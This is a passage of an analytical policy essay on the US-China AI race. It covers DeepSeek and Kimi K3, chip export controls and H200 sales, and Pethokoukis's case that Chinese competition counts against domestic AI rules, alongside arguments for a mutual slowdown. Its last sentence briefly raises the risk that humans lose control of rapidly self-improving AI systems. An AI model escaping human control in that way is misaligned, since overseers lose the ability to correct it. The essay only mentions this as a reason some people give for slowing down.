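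Pethokoukis mostly asked questions, including whether American labs' lead was permanent. Fedasiuk expected it to last for some time but to narrow. Pethokoukis's one observation was that Chinese chip suppliers "don't need to sell the best", only something good enough at a reasonable price. DeepSeek had taken much the same approach with its models.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after presenting K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. This supports the defenders of the controls up to a point, though Moonshot was still able to train a model close to the frontier. Chan blames limited capital as well as the controls for Chinese labs' lack of computing power, and nobody has separated the two effects.

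Chinese labs can get around the chip shortage by releasing open weights. Once Moonshot publishes K3's parameters, companies elsewhere can run the model on their own hardware, including Nvidia chips that Moonshot can't buy. The controls can limit how many customers a Chinese lab serves directly, but they do little to stop its models from spreading.

### Selling chips to China again

While Chinese labs were catching up, the US loosened its export controls. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again with a 15% fee. The chip analysts Lennart Heim and Chris Miller discussed the reversal on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. In December the US also agreed to license the more powerful H200. Nvidia had wanted to sell its newer Blackwell chips too, and a person familiar with the matter described the H200 as a compromise, according to ArcaMax. The chips would go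 from Taiwan to the US for a security inspection and a 25% tariff, then on to China.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that they would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for Nvidia's research and keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology. It opposed the 25% charge, which undermines these benefits by making American chips less attractive or less profitable. Senator Elizabeth Warren thought the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance".

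CSIS's *Export Controls* reports a further objection, the worry that Nvidia would fill Chinese orders with manufacturing capacity that could have produced equal or better chips for American customers. This matters only when chips are scarce, and in August 2026 Fedasiuk still described a seller's market. Pethokoukis' forecast of rising demand strengthens the objection, although he has not raised it himself, as far as his public posts show.

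The Chinese government then decided to block imports of the H200, a decision Allen examined in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. Liang had named access to such chips as his company's main problem. Beijing most likely wanted to protect Huawei's market and avoid the dependence on American chips that ITIF hoped to preserve. If so, ITIF was right that American sales could sustain that dependence, and Beijing had recognized this.

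Fedasiuk would rather send the chips to the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Japan and a few other developed economies. He told Pethokoukis that the US and its partners would have a monopoly on high-end chips for at least three more years, and should use that time to supply these markets before China could. Buyers would have to ensure that the chips did not reach Chinese companies. When Pethokoukis asked whether the government would have to steer sales towards those markets, Fedasiuk said it was "a bit of both", meaning policy and market pressure. Pethokoukis did not say which he would prefer.

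## Chinese competition as an argument against domestic AI restrictions

Domestic rules can slow American AI labs even as Washington uses export controls to slow Chinese ones. Pethokoukis was already weighing that danger in 2024, when few Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

### How the argument developed

In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, Pethokoukis interviewed Thierer, an R Street Institute analyst who wants lighter regulation of technology. In his May 2024 introduction, Pethokoukis wrote that many politicians were "recognizing" the loss of America's competitive edge as "a much more real threat than the supposed 'existential risk' of AI", the danger that AI destroys humanity. He evidently shared this view, since "recognizing" implies that it is true.

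In the interview he asked how Washington would have reacted if Tencent or Alibaba had released ChatGPT in November 2022. He thought the shock would have been "bigger than Sputnik" and that nobody would have talked about job losses or *The Terminator*, only about who was to blame for a "massive, massive defeat". Thierer replied that he had already borrowed the Sputnik line in his testimony to a House committee. Andreessen's remark about R1 came eight months later.

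Thierer went further than Pethokoukis, his host. He counted 738 AI bills pending across the country, only 111 of them federal, and wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI during a "learning period", as it had once done with internet taxes. Pethokoukis asked whether he wanted to take the matter away from the states but didn't give his own view. He called it "a big positive" that AI was developing while Congress was too dysfunctional to act, because the costs of bad regulation would become more obvious.

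In 2025 he wrote more about the risks of AI, and Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, an unofficial digest of his newsletter, summarizes several of these posts. In May he rejected a pause but argued that the US should already be talking to China about what happens after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people). In July he wrote that a world in which China develops AGI would be "far worse and possibly irreparable" for human freedom.

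Later that month he assessed the White House's largely deregulatory AI Action Plan, which proposed faster permits for data centres and power plants, support for research and exports of American technology. He called it necessary but insufficient. According to Personal Learnings, his main criticism was that the plan offered nothing on governing AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

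He also used the comparison with China to argue against policies unrelated to AI safety. In April 2025 he warned that Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of data centres and forfeit America's opportunity to China. The clearest opinion on state laws in the digest comes from a guest, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He preferred California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to disclose their safety practices, to broader bills such as Colorado's.

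On 20 May 2026, with Trump about to issue an executive order on AI safety, Pethokoukis returned to his thought experiment, adding "a mysterious startup called DeepSeek" to the Chinese companies that might have released the first powerful language model. In the scenario, America gets social media while China gets "humanity's last invention", and he ends with "Thanks a lot, Silicon Valley." Silicon Valley loses because it worked on the wrong products, without any regulator getting in its way. The scenario explains why Americans would hate to be behind, but it gives no reason to think that rules would make them fall behind.

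In July, just after New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres above a certain size, Pethokoukis wrote that opposition to data centres would delight Chinese AI firms. He predicted in Faster, Please! that such resistance would make construction slower and more expensive.

The debate then moved from data centres to the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. OpenAI and xAI supported the call, but Washington rejected it (Linford 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). On 15 September, AEI published Pethokoukis's commentary "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad".

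Six days later, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) blamed calls to permanently ban superintelligence on people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. In *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, Pethokoukis (2026) compared one such ban, proposed in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to the prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He preferred Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which the greater threat in a crisis is that frightened people make rash mistakes. He wrote that the prospect of another decade or two of slow economic growth makes him "shudder".

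Chinese competition is only one of Pethokoukis's reasons for opposing AI restrictions. On 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out, he endorsed another that doesn't depend on China. It was based on a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that faster progress can reduce the risk of extinction because humanity spends less time in dangerous transitions and a richer society will pay more for safety.

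### The four steps and what DeepSeek adds

Pethokoukis' case about China can be reconstructed like this:

1. It matters that America leads in AI rather than China.
2. Chinese labs are close behind and will not stop.
3. Restrictions at home slow American labs.
4. The ground lost to China therefore belongs among the costs of any restriction.

DeepSeek is strong evidence for the first half of step 2. R1 matched o1 within months, and later Chinese models have kept the gap short. A short lead also makes step 4 more important, because a delay that hardly matters to a country two years ahead could erase most of a lead of a few months.

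R1 is one company's release, so it is poor evidence that China "will not stop". That depends on what the Chinese government wants and what it would accept in return for slowing down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing people in the AI industry argue that America can't slow down because China won't. Many of them begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

DeepSeek also doesn't support step 1. The usual argument for that step is that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever has it first will gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how these ideas spread in American policy circles after ChatGPT and became a strategy of stopping China from reaching AGI first. R1 is not evidence about how suddenly AGI will arrive or how long the advantage would last. A lead might even be dangerous. The AI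 researcher Dan Hendrycks told Pethokoukis in May 2025 that a country close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

R1 doesn't support step 3 either, and may slightly weaken it. DeepSeek caught up when American labs faced few federal rules beyond the reporting and testing requirements in Biden's executive order. Lighter regulation would hardly have prevented that, because DeepSeek had found cheaper methods and American labs had already shown that reasoning models worked.

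Step 4 is modest, since a drawback can be worth accepting. Pethokoukis' May 2026 title claims only that concern about China "should influence" AI policy. The people Thompson describes draw a much stronger conclusion from similar premises.

### The rules he would accept

Pethokoukis supports some AI rules. By May 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had pushed the White House towards requiring government approval for the most advanced models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He responded with a post titled "AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip". As Personal Learnings summarizes it, he wanted to require labs to disclose their safety practices publicly and have them verified independently. He thought existing law covered most uses of AI, and that an approval system would protect the biggest companies from competitors.

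So Pethokoukis accepts a duty to disclose but objects when the government decides whether a model may exist. He also wants officials to prepare for AGI and superintelligence. In July 2026, he wrote in Faster, Please! that these could arrive "sooner rather than later" and that people should be "thinking hard right now" about the economic and security effects.

In the same post, Pethokoukis dismissed *AI 2040*, a scenario whose authors favour a deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. He objected to its economics rather than to the risk that China would cheat. The scenario has the American economy growing by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He thought a public backlash would make such growth impossible.

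Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *FP! Week In Review #43*, "Yes, I'm in favor of continued AI progress." He then gave five reasons for doubting that government would do much to slow it, among them political polarization, AI's potential benefits and competition with China. These reasons support a forecast of what governments will do, rather than advice on what they should do. More than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", and he wondered whether such appeals, together with the backlash against data centres, might produce a slowdown after all.

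### How much ground would rules cost?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed step 3 in November 2025. He argued that the safety rules under discussion would burden American labs too little to change the race. He estimated that America has about ten times China's computing power, so rules that used up 1% of American labs' computing budgets would lower the ratio only from 10 to 9.9.

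That works for rules whose main cost is money, but not for rules that delay releases, because extra chips can't make up for time spent waiting for approval. If America leads by five months, a one-month wait before each release would cut the lead to four months, and the loss wouldn't grow with later releases. A rule that permanently slowed American progress by 10% would do more damage. If China kept its pace, America would lose about 1.2 months of its lead each year and all of it in a little over four years.

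One could also reply to Alexander, citing Thierer's count of bills, that hundreds of rules may be expensive to comply with together even if each is cheap. But most bills never become law, and labs can often use the same document to meet several disclosure requirements.

Alexander and Pethokoukis may disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Alexander's argument applies best to rules like the report card Pethokoukis proposed. Comparing the burdens of regulation with China's progress gives reason to oppose licensing, long moratoriums and bans, but little reason to oppose publishing test results.

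Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, drew a different lesson from R1, arguing that DeepSeek shows the value of competition and oversight. Pethokoukis can agree about competition, since a little-known company had embarrassed much richer rivals, and he objects to approval systems partly because they shelter incumbents. If Washington protected a few large labs to beat China, it might remove the pressure that makes them improve.

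DeepSeek is harder to use as an argument for oversight. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023 and its labs still caught up, which shows that regulation and fast progress can coexist. However, the Chinese rules mostly govern what chatbots may tell the public, so we can't infer from them what would happen if American labs needed permission to train or release a frontier model.

### Could both countries slow down?

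The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that DeepSeek's success favours cooperation with China. On their view, step 2 counts against the rest of the argument, because if Chinese labs can catch up within months whatever America does, a lead is worth less than it seems and an agreement may be worth more. Pethokoukis has given a hearing to a similar view from the economist James Miller, who told him in October 2025 that racing China makes the danger worse and that cooperation is the only real way out.

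But an agreement needs two willing parties. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", according to Linford. This supports the claim that "China will not stop", but only weakly, because the essay also urged Washington to impede China. A government that refuses to slow down while its rival tries to hold it back could still accept limits that bind both. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss.

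In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants the US to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Hashim also combines pressure with negotiation. He would enforce the chip controls properly and stop Chinese labs from training their models on the output of American ones (distillation), but his ultimate goal is a bilateral agreement.

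Hashim thinks Moonshot probably relied partly on distillation for Kimi K3. If so, step 3 needs a qualification. A lab that learns from American models has less to copy when American labs slow down, so some of the American lead would survive even a one-sided slowdown. How much would survive depends on how far Chinese labs could get on their own, which nobody outside them knows.

*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published by Pethokoukis' own think tank, AEI, challenges the idea that slowing down means losing. In it, the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands argues that if the US is considering a slower pace, it must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. This does not refute step 4, since Brands also sees lost ground as a drawback. He wants to limit that loss by slowing both sides, whereas Pethokoukis' argument treats China's speed as fixed. A mutual slowdown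 would be hard to verify because each government would want proof that the other was not secretly training a better model, and software is much easier to hide than missiles.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks America can slow its AI research without losing its lead. He would limit research, for example by capping the computing power labs use for it, while letting companies sell and use AI as before. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which amounts to a lead of several years, rather than the few months by which its research is ahead. If American labs halved the computing power they use for research and China changed nothing, they would still have about four and a half times as much for research as China, assuming both countries start out devoting the same share to it.

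But a ninefold or tenfold advantage in computing currently puts models only months ahead, so halving the research budget might well give up the lead in models. Parrack considers that lead the less important one. He would be wrong if AI systems soon began to build much better successors, because a lead of a few months could then become very large. Some people call for a slower pace because of this same possibility, since humans might lose control of systems that improve so quickly.
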